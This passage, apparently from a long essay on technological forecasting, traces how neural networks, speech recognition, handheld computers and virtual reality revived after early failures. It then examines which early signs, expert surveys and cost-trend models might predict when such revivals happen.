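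The first applications used small vocabularies, for which Pierce had seen no economical use. *Speech Recognition Research At AT&T Bell Laboratories* (1989) describes systems that recognised single words or short strings of them, for jobs such as routing telephone calls. In 1992 AT&T introduced a system that listened for five phrases, such as "collect" and "operator", and it soon handled more than a billion calls a year.

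Dictation took longer. In 1990 Baker's company, Dragon Systems, sold a program for $9,000 that required users to pause after every word. Its 1997 successor accepted continuous speech and cost $695. Price (1998) judged in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* that the field had made remarkable progress in ten years but that machines remained significantly worse than people. They did reasonably well with a careful speaker in a quiet room, but even a little noise could make them much worse.

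### Deep networks and the Switchboard record

The best long record of progress comes from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the total number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Three wrong words, one missing and one extra in a 100-word passage give a rate of 5%.

| Year | System | Word error rate |
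|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2011 | Microsoft, older method, simple system | 27.4% |
| 2011 | Microsoft, deep network, simple system | 18.5% |
| 2016 | Microsoft, full system | 5.9% |

The two 2011 systems in the table did much worse than IBM's 2004 system because they left out many of the refinements that IBM had used. They are included for comparison with each other. Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft trained both on the same 309 hours of speech, and replacing the older acoustic model with a deep network removed about a third of the errors.

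Researchers had combined neural networks with hidden Markov models since around 1990, but the approach had not caught on. In 2012 Hinton and colleagues from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM wrote that computers and training methods had not been good enough for networks with many hidden layers and a lot of data, and that smaller networks had not improved on the standard method enough to replace it. The revival began in 2009, when Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton beat earlier systems at recognising individual speech sounds. By 2012 Google was using deep networks for voice search on phones.

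In the 2012 article, the older method also reached an error rate of 18.6% on Switchboard, but it needed about 2,000 hours of speech instead of 309. A forecaster who extended the old trend in 2008, assuming only that companies would collect more recordings, would therefore have expected some of this improvement without foreseeing deep networks.

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recognition system had reached human parity. On Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls, the system got 5.9% of words wrong, the same as the professional transcribers Microsoft had tested. On a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the system's error rate was 11.1% and the transcribers' was 11.3%. IBM disputed the claim of parity in 2017. Using more careful transcribers, it measured a human error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, compared with 5.5% for its own system. Microsoft's announcement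 was therefore a little early, and it applied only to two sets of American calls. But machines were by then close to people at a task that Pierce had thought would require a native speaker's intelligence.

In 2026, phones, meeting software and AI assistants commonly include speech recognition, but it still makes more errors when there is background noise, when people talk over one another, or when a speaker's accent was rare in its training data.

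Pierce described the systems of 1969 accurately. He was also right that general-purpose recognition was far away, since continuous dictation took 28 more years and rough parity with people took 47. He went from "does not work" to "will not work" when he made human intelligence a condition of success, because he assumed that the only way he knew to use context was the only way there was. The systems of 2016 had absorbed a great deal of knowledge about language, but they transcribed conversations very well without being able to hold one.

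### The obstacle that researchers did not name

*Timing Technology* quotes a 1970 article in which Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, described a poll of AI researchers taken the year before. Most of them thought that machines with general human-level intelligence were ten to a hundred years away, and Michie reported "fair agreement that the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations".

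Branwen's essay replies that the success of deep learning shows hardware was a huge limitation, and that the resources of fifty years ago fell short by at least a factor of a million. AlexNet gives a rough check. Together, its two cards peaked at about 3 trillion operations a second. The PDP-10 that ran Harpy managed about 350,000 instructions a second, so the cards were about nine million times as fast. At that ratio, AlexNet's six days of training would have taken the PDP-10 about 150,000 years. The fastest computer of 1969, the CDC 7600, could do perhaps ten million operations a second and would have needed about 5,000 years. The cards rarely ran at their peak, so these figures are too high, but they would have to be hundreds of times too high for AlexNet to have been practical on any computer of the time.

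Michie's respondents still had a point, because hardware was only one of at least three missing parts, and not the one researchers were stuck on. Even with a computer a million times faster, Widrow would not have known how to train a hidden layer, and nobody in 1969 had a million labelled photographs.

The lack of a training rule also hid the shortage of computing power. Minsky and Papert reported that making perceptrons larger and running them for longer usually did little good. This was true of single-layer machines, because more computing power could not overcome their proven mathematical limits. Researchers who saw that result had good reason to think faster computers would not help. They could not find out how much computing power they lacked until backpropagation gave them a network that improved with size.

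People in 1969 could have made a good forecast if they had known how much more computing power neural networks needed. The gap was a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings. At two years each, twenty doublings take forty years, which leads to 2009, the year of the Stanford test on graphics chips. A forecaster in 1969 had some idea of the rate, because in 1965 Gordon Moore had pointed out the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. But nobody could know how large a network had to be, or how many examples it needed, before it could recognise ordinary photographs.

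## Handheld computers and virtual reality headsets

Handheld computers and virtual reality headsets both flopped in the 1990s, and they lacked many of the same parts. Each needed a small, sharp screen, a fast chip that used little power, and cheap sensors. By 2016, consumers could afford all of these. By then handheld computers had become smartphones, which billions of people owned. Virtual reality had the parts too, but people still disagree about whether it has succeeded.

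### GO, the Newton and General Magic

Jerry Kaplan and two partners started GO Corporation in 1987 to build computers that people would write on with a pen. In his memoir *Startup* (1995), Kaplan says GO spent about $75 million of investors' money, and he blames much of its failure on Microsoft, which promoted rival pen software. In 1993 GO's software appeared in the EO Personal Communicator, which cost about $2,000, weighed more than two pounds and had an optional mobile phone attachment. AT&T, which had gained control of the business, closed it in 1994.

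Apple's Newton MessagePad went on sale in August 1993 for $699. Apple promised that it would turn ordinary handwriting into text and act on notes such as "lunch with Bob Friday" by adding an appointment to the calendar. About 50,000 people bought one in the first ten weeks, but sales then slowed. The handwriting software matched each handwritten word to one in its dictionary, so its mistakes were real but absurd words. In the comic strip *Doonesbury*, a Newton read "Catching on?" as "Egg freckles?", and the joke became a lasting part of the product's reputation.

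Apple fixed the Newton's handwriting recognition in 1996 with software that used a small neural network to read printed letters, and users found it far better. The MessagePad 2000 followed in 1997 with a chip eight times as fast as the original's and a sharper, backlit screen. But it cost about $950 and was too big for most pockets. Steve Jobs cancelled the Newton in February 1998, after Apple had sold perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 of all models. Since the Newton did not recover after the 1996 fix, poor handwriting recognition was not the only reason it failed.

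General Magic, which Apple spun off in 1990, came closest to imagining the modern smartphone. Branwen notes in *Timing Technology* that it shared the Media Lab's vision of a networked future built on small touchscreen devices. In 1994 Sony released the Magic Link, the first device to run General Magic's software, for about $800. It handled email, faxes and a calendar, and its owner could send small programs called agents across a private AT&T network to do tasks such as shopping. But it had to be plugged into a telephone socket to connect, and few shops or friends were on the network. Former employees remember selling only a few thousand, many of them to friends and family. By the time AT&T shut the network in 1996, people were going online through the web instead.

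### The PalmPilot did less

Jeff Hawkins's company, Palm, wrote software for the Zoomer, a $700 handheld from Casio and Tandy that came out in 1993 and sold badly. Palm then asked buyers what they did with it, and learned that most owned a personal computer and wanted to carry some of its contents around. For them, the Zoomer's real competitor was a paper diary. To find out which functions he would use, Hawkins cut a block of wood to fit his shirt pocket and carried it around, pretending to look things up on it.

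The result was the Pilot, later the PalmPilot, which went on sale in spring 1996 for $299. It kept a calendar, an address book, a to-do list and notes, and ran for weeks on two small batteries. Its processor was slower than the original Newton's and its screen had less than a third as many pixels. Palm sold more than a million in about eighteen months.

Palm avoided the handwriting problem by having users learn a simplified alphabet called Graffiti. They drew each letter in a marked box, nearly always as a single stroke, so a capital A became an upside-down V. The software didn't have to work out where one letter ended and the next began, which is much of the difficulty in reading ordinary handwriting. In a 1997 study by Scott MacKenzie and Shawn Zhang, people wrote Graffiti with 97% accuracy after five minutes of practice.

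The Pilot also needed no network. It sat in a cradle connected to a computer, and pressing a button copied changes between the two. The computer supplied the keyboard, the storage and the connection to everything else. Palm's parts were no better than Apple's, but it had chosen a job that the parts of 1996 could do. A forecaster who waits for the weakest part to improve will miss that possibility.

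By the late 1990s, three expensive communicators had failed and one simple organizer had sold in the millions. An observer could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that people wanted a cheap electronic diary and would reject anything more ambitious. This was similar to the reasonable but mistaken conclusion about videophones in 2006.

### What the iPhone had

Apple started selling the iPhone in June 2007, nine years after it gave up on the Newton.

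| Part | Newton MessagePad (1993) | iPhone (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 336 × 240 pixels, black and white, no backlight | 480 × 320 pixels, color, backlit |
| Touch | A stylus pressing on plastic | Several fingers at once on glass |
| Processor speed | 20 MHz | 412 MHz |
| Working memory | 640 kilobytes | 128 megabytes |
| Battery | Four AAA cells | Built-in lithium-ion, about 5 watt-hours |
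| Data connection | Optional modem on a phone line, 2,400 bits a second | Mobile network, up to about 200,000 bits a second, plus Wi-Fi |
| Weight | 410 grams | 135 grams |

The battery is the least obvious improvement. Four disposable AAA cells store about 7 watt-hours, more than the iPhone's battery did. But few people would buy new cells every day, and four rechargeable nickel-cadmium cells of that size stored only about 1.2 watt-hours. Lithium-ion batteries, which Sony first sold in 1991, gave a phone about four times as much energy per charge as those nickel-cadmium cells.

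A forecaster could have extrapolated some of these changes. Working memory grew about 200-fold in fourteen years, doubling every 22 months, close to the usual pace for chips. Data connection speed grew about 80-fold. The touchscreen did not follow such a curve. In the early 1980s, researchers had already built screens that sensed several fingers at once, and Apple got its version partly by buying a small company, FingerWorks, in 2005.

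Handheld computers also depended on complements outside the device, so a Newton with every part of an iPhone would still have had few places to connect to in 1993. The web had about 130 sites in the middle of that year, and only about 16 million Americans had a mobile phone subscription by the end of it. By the end of 2007, the United States had more than 250 million subscriptions, and the web held much of what people wanted to look up.

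Even people who saw the trends misjudged the timing. *Timing Technology* quotes a 2013 interview with Eric Jackson, who had expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and "was disappointed over and over again". He said forecasters can draw lines on a graph, "but we don't know the constraints". Others dismissed the iPhone just before it succeeded. In April 2007, Microsoft's head, Steve Ballmer, said it had "no chance" of a significant market share and pointed to its $500 price. The objection was fair, and Apple cut the price by $200 within ten weeks of the launch. Apple sold about six million of the first model and had shipped three billion iPhones by mid-2025.

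The flops had also helped produce the parts for later smartphones. Apple co-founded the chip designer Arm in 1990 because it needed a low-power processor for the Newton, and the iPhone's processor was an Arm design. Tony Fadell, an engineer at General Magic, later led the team that built the iPhone's hardware, and Andy Rubin, another former employee, co-founded Android, the software on most other smartphones. In the bandit picture, a failed attempt only reveals whether the time is ripe, but these failures also helped create the conditions for later products to succeed.

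### Virtual reality before smartphones

The computer scientist Ivan Sutherland built the first headset that showed computer graphics and responded to head movement, and described it in 1968. Two tiny television tubes, one for each eye, displayed the images, and a mechanical arm hanging from the ceiling tracked the position of the wearer's head. The wearer saw glowing outlines of simple shapes that seemed to float in the room, within a field of view 40 degrees wide. The headset worked, but only a well-funded laboratory could own the equipment.

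Jaron Lanier's company, VPL Research, began selling virtual reality headsets in the late 1980s. A headset cost about $9,400, the glove that tracked the wearer's hand cost about the same, and the computers that generated the graphics cost far more than both. Smithsonian Magazine's *Jaron Lanier’s Virtual Reality Future* describes predictions that students would visit the ocean floor and that people would never need to leave home. VPL failed in the early 1990s.

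Nintendo's Virtual Boy cost only $180 in 1995, but it lacked most of what makes VR work. It showed red on black, stood on a table instead of strapping to the head, and did not track the player's movements. Nintendo sold about 770,000 and dropped it within a year. Its failure is weak evidence about headsets that track head movement, though histories often cite it as proof that the public rejected VR.

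### What a headset has to do

Speed is the hardest requirement. When wearers turn their heads, the picture has to shift the other way by the same angle, or the virtual world seems to swim and many people feel sick. During a gentle turn of 60 degrees a second, a picture that is 50 milliseconds late is 3 degrees out of place, about six times the width of the full moon. At 20 milliseconds, the error is 1.2 degrees.

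The delay between a head movement and the matching picture can easily reach 50 milliseconds. At 60 frames a second, the computer takes up to 16.7 milliseconds to draw a picture, and the screen takes about as long to receive it. An ordinary liquid-crystal screen then needs 10 milliseconds or more to change color, and reading the sensors adds a few more. A screen that runs at 90 frames a second cuts the first two delays to about 11 milliseconds each. Engineers compensate for the remaining delay by predicting where the head will be when the picture appears, and by shifting the finished picture slightly at the last moment to match the latest sensor reading.

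A headset's picture can blur even when it arrives on time. If each pixel stays lit for 16.7 milliseconds, it smears across one degree when the head turns at 60 degrees a second. Lighting the pixel for only 2 milliseconds and then leaving it dark, which engineers call low persistence, reduces the smear to about an eighth of a degree.

In January 2014 Michael Abrash, then at the games company Valve, published a list of thresholds a headset had to meet for people to feel they were somewhere else. The thresholds are approximate because they came from Valve's experience with its own prototypes, not from a controlled trial.

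| Requirement | Abrash's threshold | Oculus Rift development kit (2013) | Consumer Rift (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from movement to image | 20 milliseconds, perhaps 25 | Roughly 50 | About 20 |
| Field of view | 80 degrees | About 90 | About 90 |
| Pixels for each eye | About 1,000 × 1,000 | 640 × 800 | 1,080 × 1,200 |
| Time each pixel stays lit | 3 milliseconds or less | About 17 | About 2 |
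| Head tracking | Angle to a quarter of a degree, position to a millimeter | Angle only | Angle and position |

Oculus, which brought virtual reality headsets back, made both Rifts. The development kit met one of the five thresholds, and the consumer model met more or less all of them three years later. Neither came near the resolution of the human eye, which is about 60 pixels per degree. The consumer Rift had about 12, so small text was hard to read.

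### Borrowing the phone's parts

Palmer Luckey started Oculus after years of building headsets as a teenager. He gave a prototype to John Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, who showed it to the press at the E3 games fair in June 2012. In GamesBeat's *How Oculus VR resuscitated virtual reality for games (interview part 1)*, Luckey said that Carmack's demonstrations did the most to win support. That August the company sought $250,000 on Kickstarter and raised $2.4 million. Facebook bought it in 2014 for more than $2 billion.

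In Facebook's oral history *Five Years of VR* (2021), Oculus engineer Lyle Bainbridge says that VR devices had existed before, but phone technologies, mainly displays and low-power electronics, had suddenly "made it possible to build a reasonably good VR headset". The repair company iFixit took apart the second Rift development kit in 2014 and found the front panel of a Samsung Galaxy Note 3 phone inside.

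The phone industry could pay to develop better screens because it sold far more devices than headset makers did, about 120 million smartphones in 2007 and 680 million in 2012. Suppose a new kind of screen costs $1 billion to develop. That adds $2 to the cost of each phone if 500 million are sold, but $1,000 to each headset if one million are sold. No headset company could have recovered the cost, so VR had to wait until a much larger industry needed nearly the same screen. The same was true of the gyroscopes that sense rotation. Apple first put one in a phone in 2010, and other makers followed.

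### Lanier and Luckey

In *Widening the Experiential*, Lanier told Solman (2013) that VR was taking so long to reach consumers because picture, sound, motion and interaction all had to work together, and the components had been expensive for decades. He also denied that VR had failed. He said it had become an almost universal industrial technology, and that carmakers had used it to design every vehicle of the past ten years. He said he had always predicted that consumers would get it around 2020. Solman remembered him suggesting in the 1980s that it was right around the corner, and Lanier admitted that he had been calling it close for a while.

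Luckey disagreed about the cause. *Timing Technology* quotes him saying that what stopped people from making good VR "was not technical". He said that a Rift could have been built for a few thousand dollars by late 2007 and for about $500 by mid-2008, but that nobody was paying attention.

Some engineers who discussed Branwen's essay online rejected this. One had tried to design essentially the same headset in 2011, but gave up because the screens on sale, most of them around 720 by 480 pixels, were not quite good enough. About a year later, much better screens were appearing in phones. The engineer called it a failure of imagination not to have noticed how quickly screens were improving. In Clarke's terms it was closer to a failure of nerve, because the trend was already visible.

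Another engineer, apparently from the Rift team, took a position between the two. The usable picture in the first development kit was less than 600 by 600 pixels per eye, and a team could plausibly have built something that crude in 2008. It would have been enough to show that VR games were worth making. But nobody in 2008 could have delivered the low persistence, faster and denser screens, and position tracking that a comfortable consumer product needed. An early start might have brought the 2016 launch forward by a few years.

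This is the most convincing account, and it suggests that Lanier and Luckey disagree less than their words imply. Luckey was right that a demonstration was possible earlier. In 2008, Fujitsu sold a miniature laptop whose 5.6-inch screen had the same resolution as the development kit's, 1,280 by 800 pixels. But by Luckey's own figures, the cost of a Rift fell from a few thousand dollars to $500 in about a year, which supports Lanier's point about expensive parts. Lack of attention probably accounts for a few of the 48 years between Sutherland's headset and the consumer Rift, and missing parts explain most of the rest.

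### The market in late 2026

For a while, Lanier's date looked accurate. In October 2020 Facebook (now Meta) released the Quest 2, a $299 headset that ran on a phone chip and didn't need a computer. An executive told staff that the company had sold almost 20 million Quests by early 2023.

Headset sales fell steeply in 2026. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026), VR shipments in the second quarter were 18% lower than a year earlier. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports a 22% fall for mixed reality headsets such as the Quest 3, which can show the wearer's surroundings through cameras, and a 38% fall for other VR devices. IDC's total for all headsets and glasses rose by 5%, but only because it includes display glasses, most of which work as a private screen for films and games.

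The research firm Omdia found a sharper decline. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump* reports Omdia's figure of 1.9 million headsets and display glasses combined shipped in the first half of 2026. The glasses' share had risen from 10% to 26%, which implies that headset shipments fell by about half, from 2.8 million to 1.4 million.

Part of the decline came from the rising cost of memory chips, which led Meta to raise Quest prices in April. An industry that relies on parts made for other industries benefits when those parts get cheaper, but it has little power to stop their prices from rising.

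Meta is also spending less on VR. Its Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and smart glasses, took in $443 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $4.13 billion, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put its total losses through the second quarter at nearly $88 billion. These losses include research on glasses, so they overstate what Meta has lost on VR. Tocchio's *Meta Has Over $120M In Funding For Third-Party VR Games* (2026) reports that Meta closed three of its VR game studios in January, though it still pays outside studios to make games.

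Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October that the company would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs". He counts the Meta VR Glasses as one. They weigh about 100 grams, a fifth as much as a Quest 3, because a cable connects them to a separate pocket-sized computer. They will cost $1,299.99 when they go on sale in spring 2027. *Steam Frame Is $1059 & Comes With Standalone Half-Life* (Heaney, 2026) reports that Valve is going ahead with a conventional headset, the Steam Frame, which starts at $1,059.

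Apple's attempt has gone worse. It launched the Vision Pro in February 2024 at $3,499. In August 2026 it cut about 100 jobs from the Vision Pro group, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Cuts Vision Pro Roles to Focus on Smart Glasses Push* (2026). By September the project was on "life support", according to the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman, and many Apple stores went a month without selling a headset (Velasco, 2026, *Apple's Next Vision Pro On 'Life Support' As Meta Raises The Stakes*).

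Headset makers can't borrow every part they need from phones. The Vision Pro's screens have 3,386 pixels per inch, about seven times as many as a good phone, and phone makers have no use for that density. Samsung was developing a cheaper screen with about half the density, due for mass production after 2028, but it has reportedly stopped because Apple dropped the headset that would have used it (Schwarzenbach, 2026, *Fokus liegt auf KI-Brillen*). Headset makers who want sharper pictures now have to pay for the screens themselves and spread the cost over far fewer customers than phone makers have.

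Money is moving to smart glasses, which typically take photographs, play sound and answer questions through an AI assistant. Manufacturers shipped 3.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, 35% more than a year earlier, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). Most do not surround the wearer with a virtual world, so their success looks more like a revival of Google Glass than of VR. Griffith's 2015 remark that Glass was only a little ahead of its time is more convincing now.

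### Has virtual reality revived?

Whether VR flopped depends on the use. If Lanier is right about carmakers, it never flopped as a tool for designing vehicles. Counterpoint Research finds that demand from businesses and governments is holding up in 2026. VR gaming has recovered from its failures in the 1990s and kept a real audience. Johnson (2026) reports in *Meta*, an article on the VR news site UploadVR, that in-app purchases now bring in more money on the Quest store than paid apps do, and that several free social games have each drawn more than 100,000 user ratings.

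VR has revived as a technology and as a niche product, but so far not as a mass product. In 2017 Zuckerberg set a goal of a billion people in VR. Even if each of the 20 million headsets sold by 2023 had a different owner, that would be 2% of his goal, and sales have since shrunk.

It is also unclear whether headsets still aren't good enough or people just don't want them. Headsets are still heavy, and they still make some people sick by showing them walking while their bodies stay still, a problem that a faster screen cannot fix. The Meta VR Glasses will be an imperfect test of whether weight was the main obstacle. If they sell well at $1,300, that will be strong evidence that people wanted VR all along, but poor sales could be due to the price.

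*Timing Technology* treats the Rift as the moment when VR reached the masses after decades of failure. That was a natural conclusion in 2016, when most of the technical obstacles had been overcome, but it was too early to declare a commercial revival. It would also be a mistake to rule out a revival because 2026 was a bad year, as someone might have done with the videophone in 1995. In a list of ten flops, reclassifying one case changes the revival rate by ten percentage points, so a careful list would record VR as undecided and give the rate with VR counted first as a revival and then as a failure.

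A list meant to inform forecasts of dangerous capabilities should also record when a technology first worked, separately from when it sold well. VR worked by 2016 at the latest, but a forecaster who looked only at sales could think it still doesn't.

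## Which signs came before the revivals

Neural networks, speech recognition, handheld computers and VR all came back, so their histories can show which signs a forecaster should watch for. A sign is useful only if people can see it well before the revival, so the table describes each technology as it stood five years before its revival. It dates the revivals to 2012 for neural networks and speech recognition, 2007 for handheld computers and 2016 for VR. For VR, 2016 is when headsets first worked well, since their commercial success is still undecided.

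| Sign | Neural networks in 2007 | Speech recognition in 2007 | Handheld computers in 2002 | VR in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known bottleneck that was steadily improving | Partly: computers were getting faster, but researchers were stuck on how to train deep networks | Partly: computing power and speech collections were growing, but nobody knew how much was enough | Yes: memory, screens and mobile data | Yes: screens and sensors |
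| Another industry paying for the improvement | Yes: video games | Yes: video games | Yes: phones, cameras and laptops | Yes: smartphones |
| Better results with more resources | Not yet: the main tests came in 2009 and 2010 | Yes: more recordings meant fewer errors | Partly: later Newtons worked better but did not sell | Yes: better screens and tracking made better headsets |
| Success in a narrow use | Yes: reading cheques | Yes: routing phone calls | Yes: electronic diaries | Yes: designing cars, training pilots |
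| A working demonstration that cost too much | No | Partly: research systems transcribed phone calls, with many errors | Yes: communicators at $800 to $2,000 | Yes: VPL's headsets and their computers |
| A small group that kept working | Yes | Yes: a whole research field | Yes | Yes |

Three signs were present in all four cases: another industry was paying for better parts, the technology had a narrow use, and some people had kept working on it. But it is easy to judge these signs too generously in hindsight. In 2007 anyone could see that gamers were paying for faster graphics chips, but few people had reason to connect those chips with neural networks.

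Even a forecaster who had found the right trend would not have known when it would matter. Jeffrey Funk explains in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that flash memory had to fall to a certain price before an iPhone could hold enough apps to make an app store worthwhile. In 2002, a forecaster could easily have looked up the price of flash memory but would have struggled to work out how low it needed to be.

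VR researchers kept going because they did not depend on customers. *Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999) describes how the games company Atari set up a laboratory that worked on VR, then closed it after losing $536 million in 1983. Most of its VR staff moved to federal laboratories or won government contracts. Lanier, who had designed an Atari game, built a glove for NASA, but a consumer version for Nintendo failed. The book is a study of government support for computing, so we might expect it to give the government a lot of credit, but the researchers did continue their work after Atari closed the laboratory.

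### Sales, money and publicity

Sales were a poor guide to whether a revival was coming in all four cases. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, recalls that most people rarely used speech recognition before 2010. Sales depend on the whole product, so they can stay low until the last missing part is ready. The PalmPilot sold well, but its success suggested that people wanted a cheap diary rather than a pocket computer.

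Investment and press attention often peaked before a flop. GO spent $75 million on pen computers around 1990, and the perceptron made headlines 54 years before AlexNet. In Voices of VR's *VR Pioneers Fred Brooks & Henry Fuchs on the History of VR*, Brooks and Fuchs discuss how people overpromised in the early 1990s. They add that the name "virtual reality" helped researchers form a community and explain their work to military funders. So the publicity was a poor guide to timing, but it may have helped the field survive.

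Funk also looked up market sizes for the 40 breakthroughs that *MIT Technology Review* predicted between 2001 and 2005, and found figures for 33. Only four had markets above $10 billion, and 14 had markets below $100 million. The magazine had not picked smartphones or tablets.

### Expert opinion on dates

The best record of expert opinion before a revival comes from speech recognition. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports five surveys of researchers at a leading workshop. In each survey, respondents were given statements, such as that a machine would transcribe speech as accurately as an average person, and said when each would come true or answered "never". The last column averages ten of the twelve original statements, leaving out two that were not very serious, including one about people buying keyboards because they were hoarse from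 talking to computers.

| Survey | Respondents | Median wait | "Never", all twelve statements | "Never", ten serious statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 13 years | 17% | 8% |
| 2003 | 105 | 17 years | 22% | 13% |
| 2009 | 127 | 19 years | 28% | 17% |
| 2015 | 61 | 10 years | 17% | 8% |
| 2021 | 21 | 9 years | 2% | Under 1% |

Experts were most pessimistic in 2009, the year deep networks first beat earlier systems at recognising speech sounds. In a 2016 paper, Moore and Marxer suggested that the later rise in confidence came from deep learning and from Siri, the voice assistant Apple launched in 2011. If so, the experts changed their minds because of the revival and did not predict it.

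The researchers' answers about methods were more useful. In 2003, 41% said that most systems would never abandon the standard hidden Markov models. By 2009 this had fallen to 29%, and the median date for the switch had moved from 2040 to 2033. This is only a hint that researchers were becoming more open to new methods even as they lost hope for the applications, because the samples were small and the respondents changed.

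Some of the pessimism was also reasonable. Many respondents doubted that people would book flights by talking to a computer over the phone, because websites were easier to use. Experts who are confident that a technology will arrive can be just as wrong as those who doubt it. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* quotes the head of speech research at RCA's laboratories, who wrote in 1962 that speech typewriters and translators would certainly arrive because "all significant steps have been made".

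Surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored the dates that 352 researchers gave in 2016 for 32 milestones. By his count, they were too optimistic about six, too pessimistic about six, and exactly right about some others, such as AI writing a high-school history essay in 2023. A 2022 survey asked the same questions, and AI had reached nine of the milestones by the time he wrote, all sooner than the new median dates. No median date was earlier than 2024, so any milestone already reached had to be early. Stronger evidence that the researchers were too pessimistic is that they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If their probabilities had been accurate, we would expect about three such surprises in 32.

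The median date also moved three years later between the two surveys, so many respondents may have been naming a wait that sounded reasonable, regardless of the year they were asked. After ChatGPT came out, the dates moved earlier instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an average shift of one year between 2022 and 2023.

People may do better when they forecast a measured score over a short period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. But the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low.

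### Did technologies that never returned show the same signs?

A sign does not help predict a revival if technologies that have not returned show it just as often as those that have. The rocket pack, the supersonic airliner and 3-D television all worked in public, found a narrow use (in stunt flights, luxury travel and cinemas, respectively) and kept some developers after the public lost interest. These signs show that a technology is possible and that somebody cares about it, but they are weak evidence that it will return.

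The signs about bottlenecks separate the two groups better. No other industry was about to solve the rocket pack's fuel problem, or needed an engine that could carry passengers cheaply at twice the speed of sound. 3-D television is an exception, and it shows that another industry's money helps only if it improves the part that is holding the technology back. Makers of phones and ordinary televisions kept paying for better screens, but this did not get rid of the glasses or make people want the effect.

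Rapid improvement isn't enough either. Funk studied 13 technologies that improved quickly before anyone sold them in quantity, including organic transistors, quantum-dot solar cells and superconducting circuits. He checked a list of 143 start-ups worth at least a billion dollars each and found none built on quantum dots, superconductors or quantum computers. Some of these technologies may still succeed, but improvement had not yet made them competitive.

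Sometimes a rival's price holds a technology back. *Cyclical long-term Development of Complex Technologies* (Schmoch and Thielmann, 2012) cites a study which found that moderate oil prices were holding back fuel-cell cars more than unsolved technical problems were. Hydrogen storage and the lack of filling stations were also obstacles. A forecaster who followed only the fuel cell would have missed all three.

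Schmoch and Thielmann also come closest to counting comebacks. In 22 of 44 complex technologies, patent applications rose, fell and then rose again. For industrial robots, the second rise began about 25 years after the first visible activity. But 22 of 44 is not a revival rate, because patents measure inventors' effort rather than product success, and some of the other 22 technologies may never have declined.

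Schmoch found that turning points in scientific publications came before those in patents, so a renewed rise in research papers may be an early sign of a revival. But he was looking back over complete records, and a forecaster in the middle of a slump would find it harder to tell a real turning point from a brief recovery.

### How far ahead a cost trend can be trusted

The best statistical evidence is about steady improvement. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Starting from many past dates, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead by extending the average yearly change over the previous five years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

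Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, the log of the cost changes by a steady amount μ plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

A shock is permanent in this model, so a bad year makes every later year more expensive than it would have been. If a forecaster estimates μ from *m* years of changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

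τ + τ²/*m*.

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/*m* term comes from getting μ slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With five years of data, the expression equals 10 at five years ahead and 100 at twenty, so the typical error is about three times as large at twenty years.

The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. They were larger than this simple version of the formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this. Beyond about eleven years, costs showed some sign of falling more slowly than forecast.

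The corrected formula can also show how precisely a forecaster could date a revival that depends on a part becoming cheaper. Solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year and transistors about 40%. At those rates, after about seven years solar panels would fall to half their starting price and transistors to 1/32 of theirs. The table gives the chance that each would be at or below its target price after a given number of years, based on Farmer and Lafond's estimates of how much each price fluctuates.

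| Years ahead | Solar panels at half the price | Transistors at 1/32 of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | Under 1% |
| 5 | 34% | 10% |
| 7 | About 50% | About 50% |
| 10 | 66% | 91% |
| 15 | 80% | Over 99% |

Both forecasts have the same central date, but the transistor forecast is much more precise. It would probably be right to within a few years, while the solar panels could easily take three years or fifteen.

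These results probably make trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether its cost was falling, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. One of the technologies they left out was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Their method also needs years of cost data, which seldom exist for a product that flops and disappears. It is therefore more useful for a complement, such as a screen or a battery, than for the flop itself.

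Even so, trends seem to predict costs better than expert judgement does. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Simple trend models came closer than the experts, whose ranges were generally too narrow to include the actual cost. Nearly all the forecasts, by both methods, underestimated progress.

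### Why the exact year is hard to predict

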